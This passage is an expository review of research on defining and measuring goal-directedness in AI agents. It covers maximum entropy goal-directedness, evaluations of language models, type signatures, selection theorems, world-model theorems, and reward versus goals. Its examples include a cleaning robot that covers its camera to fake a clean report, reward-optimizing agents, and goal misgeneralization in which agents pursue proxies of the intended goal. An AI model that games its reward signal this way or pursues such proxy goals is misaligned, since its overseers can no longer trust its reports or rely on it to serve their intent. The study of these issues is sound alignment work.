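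The definition also rules out the interpretation that the homeowner wants a dirty floor, since almost any random policy would leave the floor dirtier. It does this by assuming that a system with a goal is good at achieving it. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, and the definition would give the wrong answer for a person who really did defeat their own purposes. No program can compute $K$ exactly, so in practice the definition can only guide the design of approximations.

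### Systems that would adapt

Something can reliably achieve an outcome without pursuing it. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. They object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does, and so might classify the rock as an agent. Kenton and colleagues instead define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. The rock isn't an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

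Their main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7$, and going left with probability 0.3. An experimenter changes these conditions and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about each change. If the cheese is now usually on the left, a mouse that wants cheese goes left. It also goes left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

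So the mouse responds both to where it will end up and to where the cheese is. To find out which it cares about for its own sake, the experimenter breaks the connection between them, for example by handing out cheese at random regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, it wanted to reach a particular square only to get the cheese.

This experiment gives evidence about the domain of a goal, which watching the mouse in a single setting can't provide. Kenton and colleagues prove that a systematic version of the experiment identifies a system's decisions and the variables its goal is about. The proof assumes that the experimenter can make all the necessary changes, and that agents learn about each change and respond optimally. This last assumption is strong and normative, and people don't satisfy it.

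Under this definition, the thermostat wired to an air conditioner isn't an agent because it doesn't adapt, but the thermostat together with its designers is, because they would have built it differently. Likewise, a policy from reinforcement learning usually stays fixed after training, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces. Language models may be an exception, since they can respond to a change described in their prompt without retraining.

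### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that the adaptation test requires someone to decide in advance which variables describe how the world works and which describe what happens in it. The same mouse can count as an agent or not, depending on this choice. Their own measure gives a degree of goal-directedness instead of a yes or no, based on how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming the system pursues a utility function $U$ than by guessing at random.

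The observer needs a prediction of how an agent with goal $U$ would act. Agents can be more or less competent, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of expected utility that a policy could reach. For each level, they take the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible, to avoid building in any other assumption. With a single decision, this policy is

$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,s]}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a',s]}},$$

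where $\beta$ measures how strongly the agent favours better actions. If $\beta=0$, it acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows, it comes to choose only the best action. The *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, of a policy $\pi$ uses whichever $\beta$ predicts it best:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log\pi_\beta(a\mid s)-\log\tfrac{1}{|A|}\right],$$

where $|A|$ is the number of available actions. For a series of decisions, the terms add up.

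Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or its right, and goes towards it 90 per cent of the time. Let $U$ be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

1. The best prediction also gives "towards the cheese" a probability of 0.9. This requires $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta})=0.9$, so $\beta=\ln 3\approx1.10$.
2. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves under this prediction is $0.9\ln0.9+0.1\ln0.1=-0.325$.
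3. A uniform guess gives each move probability 0.5, and an average of $\ln0.5=-0.693$.
4. The difference is 0.368 nats. (A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.)

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG in nats |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.693 |
| 90% | 0.368 |
| 80% | 0.193 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.368 |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. A negative $\beta$ describes an agent that favours worse actions, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 90 per cent of the time scores as high as one that seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple correction that makes the score negative if the policy does worse than random. The correction is a normative assumption like Kosoy's.

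MEG can sometimes distinguish goals with different domains. Suppose the cleaning robot, which can clean, cover its camera or wait, always covers the camera. For the goal of a "no dirt" report, covering is the single best move, so the robot scores the maximum for three options, $\ln3\approx1.10$. For the goal of a clean floor, covering and waiting are equally bad, and with the correction the score is $-\ln1.5\approx-0.41$. But if the robot can't cover its camera, the two goals always get the same score.

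The measure is also poor at separating ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a target only through certain other variables, it is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. A robot that can please its owner only by changing the state of the floor will score at least as high for goals about the floor as for goals about the owner's pleasure. The adaptation experiment can separate the two if someone can break the link between them.

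An observer who doesn't know a system's utility function can choose some variables and search for the function of them that gives the highest score. But if those variables include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score.

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions on a small grid with a cliff along one edge, using policies that were optimal for goal regions of one to four squares. With the true reward function, MEG fell from 37.8 for one square to 18.9 for four, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. When an algorithm searched for the utility function, MEG stayed between about 32 and 35. The policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the search could find a narrower goal, consisting of only those squares, that predicted the policies better than the true goal did.

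### Tests on language models

A system may fail at a task because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

$$\text{goal-directedness}=\frac{\text{actual performance}-\text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of its abilities}-\text{random performance}}.$$

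In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of three to five simulated blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. To find out how accurately the model could measure, the team separately asked it for the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 choices of blocks with errors of that size. If random pairs average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 17 cm and the model's real towers average 16.5 cm, its score is $(16.5-15)/(17-15)=0.75$.

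The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task.

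The score measures only how strongly a model pursues the goal in its prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained models to keep their outputs short, which would conflict with careful measurement. A model with a low score may therefore be pursuing the stated goal weakly while pursuing another one strongly. The method also assumes that a model makes fuller use of its abilities on the small tasks used to estimate them.

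*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. In the behavioural tests, the researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids (7×7) to 78.7 per cent on the largest (15×15), and from 100 per cent on open floors to 66.6 per cent in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

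The researchers then added a key. When the model needed the key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who saw only these runs might conclude that the model had a second, weaker goal of collecting keys.

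The researchers trained a small neural network, called a *probe*, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activations, which showed how the model represented the grid. Before the model began its written reasoning, the probe identified about 75 per cent of squares correctly. On average, it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the reconstructed map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. They conclude that many of the model's errors came from an imprecise representation of the grid, not from a failure to pursue the goal.

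That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. If the model acted on the reconstructed map, the map should predict its moves better than the real grid does, yet in nearly every setting it predicted them slightly worse. The researchers suggest this is because they had reduced the model's uncertainty to a single best guess for each position. Considering several likely positions raised the match above that of the real grid, but each extra position gives a move another chance to count as optimal, so the match would rise somewhat even if the map were wrong. In preliminary experiments, they also tried to change the model's moves by altering its activations. Altering a single layer at the places where the probe read the activations had no effect. The moves changed only when they altered all layers at once, at other places. The probe may therefore have found information that the model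 contained but didn't use there.

After the model had reasoned, the map was harder to recover but the next move was easier to predict. A second kind of probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent by guessing. Before reasoning, this probe predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent by guessing. The model therefore seems to have had at least a rough plan before it wrote anything down.

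### Relative to which goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard deny that any of these methods measures an objective property, and not only because it is unclear which cheese a mouse wants. In their view, a score describes how well a modelling framework fits a system. They point to several other problems:

- If a mouse gets the same result whichever way it goes, random behaviour and optimal behaviour look the same.
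- If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on its beliefs about the other's. The calculation soon becomes intractable.
- Systems can implement the same goal in very different ways, so a probe trained on some systems may fail on others.
- A mouse may pursue cheese while representing only "something yellow", in which case part of what makes cheese its goal lies outside its head.

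Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, but their classifiers did no better than chance at identifying a network's task from its weights. This suggests that goals can be hard to read from raw weights, though they acknowledge that the choice of classifier may explain the failure. The grid-world probes had more success using activations, but the goal's location was already in the model's prompt. Finding an unstated goal would be much harder.

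MacDermott and colleagues had already accepted much of this criticism. They define MEG relative to a utility function or a set of variables, and describe it as the evidence that those variables provide about a policy's goal-directedness. A mouse that can't affect the outcome scores zero, which seems right because its behaviour provides no evidence. A relative measure can still be objective. People who agree on a frame of reference can agree on an object's speed, and two observers who agree on the environment, the available actions and the candidate goal will calculate the same MEG. The problem of the competing mice is a separate objection, because it shows that the calculation can be impractical.

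This reply leaves open which candidate goals an observer should consider. Experiments can help when two candidates would lead to different behaviour. To find out whether the mouse is after cheese or anything yellow, someone can offer it a yellow sponge. No such experiment could distinguish the owner who wants a clean floor from the one who wants a dirty floor and always acts against that wish, because both would do the same thing in every situation. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings.

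## Type signatures for whole agents, since 2021

Every method of inferring a goal from behaviour relies on an assumption about how goals lead to actions. A type signature for a whole agent states such an assumption in its most general form, because it specifies only what the agent takes in and returns. Scott Garrabrant proposed a very short one in *(A → B) → A* (2018). Wentworth's 2021 essay set the harder task of deriving an agent's type from the process that produced it instead of postulating one.

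### Acting because of the result

In Garrabrant's signature, $(A\to B)\to A$, $A$ is an action and $B$ is a goal. The inner arrow means that the action would bring about the goal, and the outer arrow means that this fact causes the action. For example, someone opens the fridge because this would get them milk, and they would go to the cellar instead if the milk were there. A stone rolling into a valley doesn't fit the signature, because it doesn't roll because of where rolling leads.

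The arrows can also be functions. Then $A$ is the set of available actions, $B$ is the set of possible results, and a function $f:A\to B$ gives the result of each action. An agent is a function $k$ that takes $f$ and returns an action.

The inner function could be either the agent's belief or a fact about what its actions would do. Suppose a cleaning robot can sweep, mop or vacuum, and predicts that the resulting floor quality will be 2, 5 and 3 respectively. It mops, but the mop split overnight, so mopping now leaves a quality of 1. If $f$ is the robot's prediction and $t$ is the true function, the robot aims at $f(k(f))=5$ and gets $t(k(f))=1$. If the inner function is a belief, the robot still fits the signature, because it chose its action based on its prediction. If the inner function is a fact, the robot doesn't fit, because the fact changed and its action didn't. A robot that notices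 the split mop and vacuums instead fits on both readings.

An engineer building an agent needs the belief reading, since the program has to store a prediction. An observer who can't see inside a system can use the factual reading, by changing what the actions do and watching whether the system changes its choice. Kenton and colleagues use the same test in their definition of an agent. The factual reading also covers processes without beliefs. A commenter on Garrabrant's post suggests natural selection, in which a mutation spreads because of its effect on fitness. Garrabrant's example is gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, which takes information about how small changes would affect a score and returns a small change.

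Garrabrant also argues that the outer arrow must lose information. With three actions and two possible results, there are $2^3=8$ functions $f$ but only three actions to return, so the agent must take the same action in some different situations. This matters in games, where each player chooses an action based on how their actions affect their results, and that relationship depends on the other player. If each action encoded the player's whole situation, the two players' choices could contradict each other. But another commenter objected that the conclusion is weak, since two functions can obviously have their maximum at the same action.

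### Selection functions

Computer scientists had already developed a theory of functions of this type to study proofs and games. *Higher-order Games with Dependent Types* (Escardó and Oliva, 2022) defines a *selection function* as any function $\varepsilon:(X\to R)\to X$, where $X$ is a set of moves and $R$ a set of outcomes. A *quantifier* is a function $\varphi:(X\to R)\to R$, which returns an outcome instead of a move. The name comes from logic. If $R$ contains only true and false, "there is an $x$ such that" is a quantifier, because it takes a condition on $X$ and returns true or false.

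The standard examples are argmax and max. Let $p$ give the robot's predicted floor qualities, with $p(\text{sweep})=2$, $p(\text{mop})=5$ and $p(\text{vacuum})=3$. Then

$$\operatorname{argmax}(p)=\text{mop},\qquad \max(p)=5.$$

Argmax returns the action that gives the robot the highest payoff, and max returns that payoff. A selection function $\varepsilon$ *attains* a quantifier $\varphi$ if its move always produces the quantifier's outcome, so that $p(\varepsilon(p))=\varphi(p)$ for every $p$. Argmax attains max, as in the robot's case, where $p(\text{mop})=5$. The quantifier is often easier to know than the selection function. A commenter on Garrabrant's post gives the example of predicting that Garry Kasparov will win a chess game without knowing which moves he will play.

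Selection functions can combine into plans. Suppose a child who wants the floor to look bad tracks mud into either the hall or the kitchen, and the robot then sweeps or mops that room. In the hall, sweeping gives 4 and mopping gives 3. In the kitchen, sweeping gives 1 and mopping gives 2. Combining the two players means first applying the robot's argmax to each room, which gives "sweep, 4" for the hall and "mop, 2" for the kitchen, and then applying the child's argmin to these results, which gives the kitchen. This is backward induction, the usual way to solve a game from the last move to the first. Escardó and Oliva prove that it works for other selection functions too, including in games where the available moves depend on earlier ones.

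Their framework separates a game's rules from its players' goals. In noughts and crosses, one player uses min and the other uses max on the outcomes −1, 0 and 1. To describe a version in which the players try to avoid getting three in a row, Escardó and Oliva swap the two quantifiers and change nothing else. (Both games end in a draw with best play.)

Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2014), in *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games*, propose that an agent's goal is a quantifier. Their quantifiers return a set of acceptable outcomes, so an agent with incomplete preferences can accept every outcome to which it prefers no other. Maximising a utility function is a special case. So is the goal of voting for the winner, whoever that is. Suppose two judges in a beauty contest have voted for Ann and Ben, a third judge with this goal has yet to vote, and Ann wins any tie. A vote for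 Ann or Ben elects that candidate, while a vote for Cleo creates a three-way tie, which Ann wins. The third judge is therefore happy to vote for Ann or Ben but not for Cleo. No utility function on winners can express this, because votes for Ann and Cleo both elect Ann. The quantifier can't distinguish these two votes either, as it returns only acceptable winners, but a selection function can, because it returns votes.

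A utility function can represent the judge's goal if an outcome includes the vote as well as the winner. Hedges and colleagues acknowledge that a modeller can redefine outcomes this way, but argue that their framework avoids the need to do it by hand. The gain is more in convenience than in the range of goals an agent can have, much like the gain from adding a memory to a Markov reward.

### What the signature leaves out

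The signature $(A\to B)\to A$ doesn't determine where the goal is. If the results are numbers that already measure how good each floor is, the agent can be a general-purpose argmax, and changing the numbers changes its goal. If the results are descriptions such as "clean and wet", the function $k$ must contain a ranking of them, and changing the goal means rewriting $k$. The signature also allows an agent with no goal. A machine that always mops, whatever $f$ is, has the right type, because a function may ignore its input.

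The signature also leaves out uncertainty, since $f$ gives exactly one result for each action. This is easy to fix by letting the results be probability distributions, as Hedges and colleagues suggest. Learning is harder to add, because if $f$ is read as the agent's beliefs, the agent needs a way to acquire and correct $f$, and the signature includes neither observations nor memory.

The signature also assumes that we already know which events are the agent's actions. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant tries to avoid assuming a fixed boundary between those actions and other events. A *Cartesian frame* over a set $W$ of possible worlds consists of a set $A$ of ways the agent could be, a set $E$ of ways the environment could be, and a function $A\times E\to W$ that gives the world resulting from each combination. Each world is a whole history. This table shows a frame for someone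 who sees the weather before deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

| The agent | It rains | It is sunny |
|---|---|---|
| Always carries | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Never carries | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carries only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carries only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

The frame doesn't list inputs and outputs. Garrabrant derives counterparts of both from the table:

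- The agent *controls* a fact if some row makes it true in every column and some other row makes it false in every column. Here the agent controls whether it carries an umbrella. It also controls whether its umbrella matches the weather.
- The agent *observes* a fact if, for any two rows, there is a row that copies one of them when the fact is true and the other when it is false. Here the agent observes whether it rains. Without the last two rows, it wouldn't.

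Garrabrant proves that no agent can both control and observe the same fact if there is at least one possible environment. Otherwise it could follow the policy "carry an umbrella if and only if I don't carry one". Oddly, if we add a column in which a meteor destroys the Earth before the agent is born, the agent no longer controls anything, because no row can make a difference in that column. It can still ensure that it carries an umbrella unless the meteor strikes.

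Many frames can describe the same worlds, so a theorist can use one for a robot's computer and another for the whole robot without deciding which is really the agent.

Cartesian frames contain no goals, and Garrabrant says they are about what an agent *could* do. Each column of the table gives a world for every option, so it is a function of Garrabrant's earlier type $A\to B$. The frame thus describes the possible inner functions but does not include the outer arrow.

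### Deriving the type

Wentworth proposed looking for *selection theorems*, results about which types of agent natural selection, machine learning or economic competition will favour in a broad class of environments. A theorem can qualify without mentioning selection, for example by proving something about every optimal system. Most such theorems assume part of an agent's type and derive another part. Wentworth counts the coherence theorems as early examples, and expects that for some time each new theorem will settle only one aspect of the type. One suggested starting point is to generalise from biological facts, such as that animals which never move usually don't develop brains.

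The *Kelly criterion*, a rule for repeated betting, shows how selection can determine a goal. Suppose traders repeatedly bet on heads with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. A winning bet pays an amount equal to the stake. Each trader starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes a fixed fraction of their current wealth on every bet. The typical trader wins 60 of the first 100 bets.

| Fraction staked | Average wealth after 100 bets | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses |
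|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 50.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | about 13,800 | 0.03 |
| 1 | about 83 million | 0 |

Staking everything gives the highest average, but only because of a tiny chance of winning every bet. Almost everyone who does it is ruined. In the long run, a trader who stakes a fraction $x$ grows at the rate

$$0.6\ln(1+x)+0.4\ln(1-x),$$

which is highest at $x=0.2$. This is the expected change in the logarithm of wealth. When bets are independent and traders can stake any part of their wealth, those who maximise expected log wealth almost surely outgrow those who follow a substantially different rule. They end up owning most of the money, so they are the traders an observer should expect to find.

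The argument yields a specific utility function, the logarithm, and a specific domain, wealth, but it is no reason for anyone to *want* log wealth. A trader who cares about average wealth after 100 bets is right to stake everything, even though that trader will probably disappear from the market. The argument also doesn't show that the survivors calculate logarithms, since a trader who always stakes a fifth out of habit does just as well on this coin.

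### Whether "agent" is the right category

DragonGod strongly supports the programme, despite doubting in a review of Wentworth's essay that pretrained language models are agents. DragonGod compares the programme to the theory of algorithms, in which a short proof shows that any method of sorting by comparing pairs of items needs at least about $n\log n$ comparisons in the worst case, for any program on any computer. DragonGod hopes for equally general guarantees about the safety of AI systems, which would still hold if people built the systems differently.

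A theorem about agents can't provide this if the important systems aren't agents. Describing a calculator as an agent in an environment, for example, doesn't help us predict what it will display. DragonGod therefore proposes theorems about "artifacts", meaning anything an optimisation process produces. "Constructor theorems" would derive what optimising for a given objective tends to produce, while "artifact theorems" would derive which objectives could have produced a given kind of system.

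The wider category avoids assuming the conclusion, but it includes calculators, brains and sorting algorithms, so it is hard to see what a theorem about all of them could establish about goals. Several later results take a middle course, assuming that a system performs well at certain tasks and deriving what information it must contain, whatever its design.

### Robust choices reveal a causal model

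The *good regulator theorem* of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) suggests why the details of such theorems matter. People often cite it as a proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that it shows only that some optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. The response could be the same for every state, so the regulator need not contain much of a model.

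Richens and Everitt ask what an agent must know to keep making good decisions when the world changes. The changes are *interventions*, which set or transform a variable from outside, either with certainty or with some probability. The agent is told about each intervention but cannot practise under it. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent always chooses optimally, its choices are enough to work out the causal relations and probabilities among all the variables that matter to its decision, including ones it never observes.

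The proof looks for the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a cleaning robot charges either its mop or its vacuum cleaner overnight. It scores 1 if the mop is ready on a muddy morning or the vacuum cleaner on a dry one, and 0 otherwise. We want to know the probability $\theta$ it should give to a muddy floor. We tell the robot that we will tip mud on the floor with probability $q$ and otherwise leave the floor alone. The total probability of mud is then $q+(1-q)\theta$, and the robot should charge the mop once this exceeds 0.5. If it switches at $q=0.375$, then

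$$\theta=\frac{0.5-0.375}{1-0.375}=0.2.$$

The same method finds causes. Suppose we soak the path outside, and the robot now charges its mop. We then raise the probability $q$ of drying the floor before morning, and the robot goes back to charging the vacuum cleaner at $q=0.375$. The probability of mud after soaking the path must be $0.5/0.625=0.8$, so a wet path causes mud. If we instead force the barometer to read "rain" and the switch point doesn't move, the barometer doesn't cause mud, even if low readings and muddy floors usually go together.

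The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how much the agent's utility varies but not its average. If the agent is nearly optimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to its shortfall, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt confirmed on 1,000 simulated environments that better decisions allow a more accurate reconstruction.

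The agent in this theorem has a single fixed utility function, and the observer has to know it. Suppose having the mop ready on a muddy morning is really worth 3. The robot then switches when the probability of mud reaches 0.25, which happens at $q=0.0625$. An observer who assumed equal payoffs would calculate $\theta$ as about 0.47 instead of 0.2. In this example the observer could measure the payoffs separately, by mixing a floor that is certain to be muddy with one that is certain to be dry. But that works only if the robot is trying to score high rather than low, an assumption that behaviour can't confirm.

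The proof also requires that the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that matter to its utility. Charging a battery qualifies, but cleaning a floor doesn't. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to tasks like cleaning.

### An agent that takes goals as inputs

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, allow the agent to act on its environment, and they change the agent's type. Their agent is a function

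$$\pi:(h_t,\psi)\mapsto a_t,$$

which takes a history $h_t$ and a goal $\psi$ and returns an action. The goal is an input, like an instruction to an assistant, so the agent has no fixed goal of its own.

Each goal is a formula in temporal logic. It consists of subgoals that the agent must achieve in order, each either immediately, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also offer alternatives joined by "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine in a fixed series of steps *or* find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The theorem assumes that for every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

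Under this assumption, the agent's policy contains enough information to estimate the probability of every transition in its environment. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a state $s$, an action $a$ and a possible next state $s'$.
2. Give the agent an either-or goal that involves trying $a$ in $s$ a total of $n$ times, returning to $s$ after each attempt. It succeeds if it commits to "$s'$ follows at most $r$ times" and this happens, or if it commits to "$s'$ follows more than $r$ times" and that happens.
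3. Repeat this for each $r$ from 0 to $n$, and find where the agent switches from "more than $r$" to "at most $r$".
4. The switch occurs near the median number of successes, so dividing it by $n$ gives an estimate of the probability that $s'$ follows.

Suppose the transition is from a dirty floor to a clean one and has a true probability of 0.8. With ten attempts, the chance of at most seven successes is 0.32 and the chance of at most eight is 0.62, so an optimal agent switches at $r=8$. This places the probability between about 0.74 and 0.84. With 100 attempts, the switch at $r=80$ narrows the range to between about 0.794 and 0.804. We can infer these ranges from the robot's commitments alone, without watching it clean.

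For an imperfect agent, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate $\hat P$ of a probability $P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The error therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the agent handles longer tasks. With $P=0.8$ and $\delta=0.1$, it is at most 0.06 for $n=100$ and 0.019 for $n=1{,}000$. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate must have a fairly accurate model if it maintains that rate on long tasks, with an error of at most 0.057 for $n=1{,}000$. When $\delta$ is small and $n$ is large, the error is of order $\delta/\sqrt n+1/n$.

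Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. If every goal must be achieved immediately after the first action, the agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed but not how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any information about the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy. Several safety proposals require agents to be myopic in this sense, so the theorem does not guarantee that those agents would contain a model worth extracting.

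The team trained agents on random behaviour in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals at every depth, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. But the team could still extract accurate models from agents that did well on average at deeper goals, and the average error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$.

The theorem is about information, and it doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. A table listing the right action for every history and goal would also satisfy it. An engineer who wants to inspect the agent's model may have to reconstruct it from the agent's choices, because the agent may have no separate part that contains it. The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, that the environment has finitely many states, and that every state is reachable from every other.

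Richens and colleagues describe their result as the third side of a triangle. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model, and their method derives a model from a policy and a goal. Because the observer has to supply the goals, the method can't discover what goals an unfamiliar system has. Wentworth wanted selection theorems to reveal what type of thing a goal is, but Richens and colleagues choose the type at the start.

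An agent that can handle many goals may also know less about its world than one that can handle many changes to it. Suppose two features of a room always change together. To achieve any goal in this room, an agent needs to predict how they change, but it doesn't need to know which one causes the other. It would need to know this if someone intervened to change one of them, as in Richens and Everitt's theorem.

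### When an agent needs memory

In March 2026, Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* extended these results to agents that, like most real ones, receive only partial observations. The agents may also choose at random, and they need to do well only on average over a set of tasks.

Each of Nayebi's tasks is a bet on a *test*, which specifies a series of actions and a condition on what the agent will then observe. The agent bets on whether the condition will hold, somebody carries out the actions, and the agent succeeds if its bet was right. If the condition has a probability of 0.9, always betting "yes" succeeds 90 per cent of the time. An agent that bets "no" one time in ten succeeds $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=82$ per cent of the time, which is about 9 per cent less than the best possible rate. So an agent with a small average shortfall must usually bet on the likelier outcome when the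 odds aren't close to even.

Nayebi derives a need for memory from this. In the earlier example, the office robot's last camera report is "no dirt", either because it cleaned the floor or because it covered the camera. The test is to uncover the camera and look again, and the robot bets on whether the report will still be "no dirt". It certainly will be if the robot cleaned the floor, and it certainly won't be if the robot covered the camera. A robot that remembers only its last report must bet the same way in both cases, so it loses half its bets if the two cases are equally common. To do better, it needs a memory that distinguishes the two histories, which is the same distinction Hibbard's robot needed in order to have a goal about the floor.

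Good bets don't show that an agent knows everything it would need for other tasks. An agent bets "yes" whether the condition has a probability of 0.6 or 0.9, and Nayebi constructs two environments in which the best bet is always the same although the probabilities differ. An observer can recover the probabilities by offering the agent a choice between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and then varying that chance. If the agent prefers the test to a lottery with a 0.7 chance, but not to one with a 0.8 chance, the probability is between 0.7 and 0.8. With $K$ evenly spaced lotteries and an average shortfall of $\bar\delta$, the average squared error is at most $2\bar\delta+1/(4K^2)$. For an optimal agent and ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05.

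Nayebi emphasises that what an agent must represent depends on its tasks. No theorem of this kind can force an agent to distinguish between situations that its tasks never test. A robot can forget that it covered the camera if its tasks never depend on whether the camera is covered. When a mixture of tasks requires opposite bets in different circumstances, the agent must keep track of which circumstances it is in. Nayebi compares the variables that track this to emotions, though the proof requires only that the agent's memory distinguish the circumstances.

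The goals in these theorems are again inputs, and each is a single bet that the agent wins or loses. A system might predict well enough to win every bet whatever its own goal is, or even if it has none. But the results bear on whether two agents could share a goal. Nayebi proves that if two agents come arbitrarily close to optimal on the same bets, and neither remembers more than the bets require, their memories match up to a relabelling. Someone could then translate a goal about the contents of one agent's memory into a goal about the other's. An owner and a robot would meet these conditions only if the same tasks had shaped them both and neither had learned anything else.

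## Alternatives to a single utility function, since 2022

In the theorems of Nayebi and of Richens and colleagues, the agent receives its goal as an input. In reinforcement learning, designers usually supply only a reward. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a capable system generally won't adopt that reward as its goal, contrary to what many people expect. Several other proposals also drop the idea that an agent's goal is one fixed function it maximises.

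### What reward does to a network

Turner's argument starts from the role of reward in training. In a simple policy-gradient method, the training algorithm changes the network's weights $w$ after each action by

$$\Delta w=\alpha\,G_t\,\nabla_w\ln\pi_w(a_t\mid h_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size, $G_t$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ onwards, and the gradient is the direction that makes the action more likely. A high reward therefore makes the network more likely to act the same way in similar situations. The policy's only input is the history, which need not include the reward. Reward and utility thus have different types. A utility function compares outcomes, while reward is an input to the algorithm that rewrites the agent.

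Suppose someone presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, such as those for recognising rubbish and grabbing it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it, because training never strengthened any computations about the button. It even has a reason not to, since pressing the button might train it to care about buttons and leave rubbish on the floor. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting reward to completing the task when it can't do both.

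Turner answers the objection that training selects systems that earn a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Theorems that guarantee convergence to the reward-maximising policy don't support the objection either, because they require the agent to explore everything. For example, cocaine would be very rewarding to someone who has never tried it, but this doesn't force them to seek it out.

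The reply shows that reward-seeking isn't inevitable, but not that it is unlikely. In 2023 Turner added that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the agent learns a policy without learning a separate model to plan with. An agent designed to plan how to maximise its reward signal, such as AIXI, is a reward optimiser.

### Goals that fit the training

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that agents do learn goals that merely accompany reward. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end. They trained another agent to open chests, which required keys, in levels where keys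 were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, as if keys were a goal in themselves and not just a means of opening chests.

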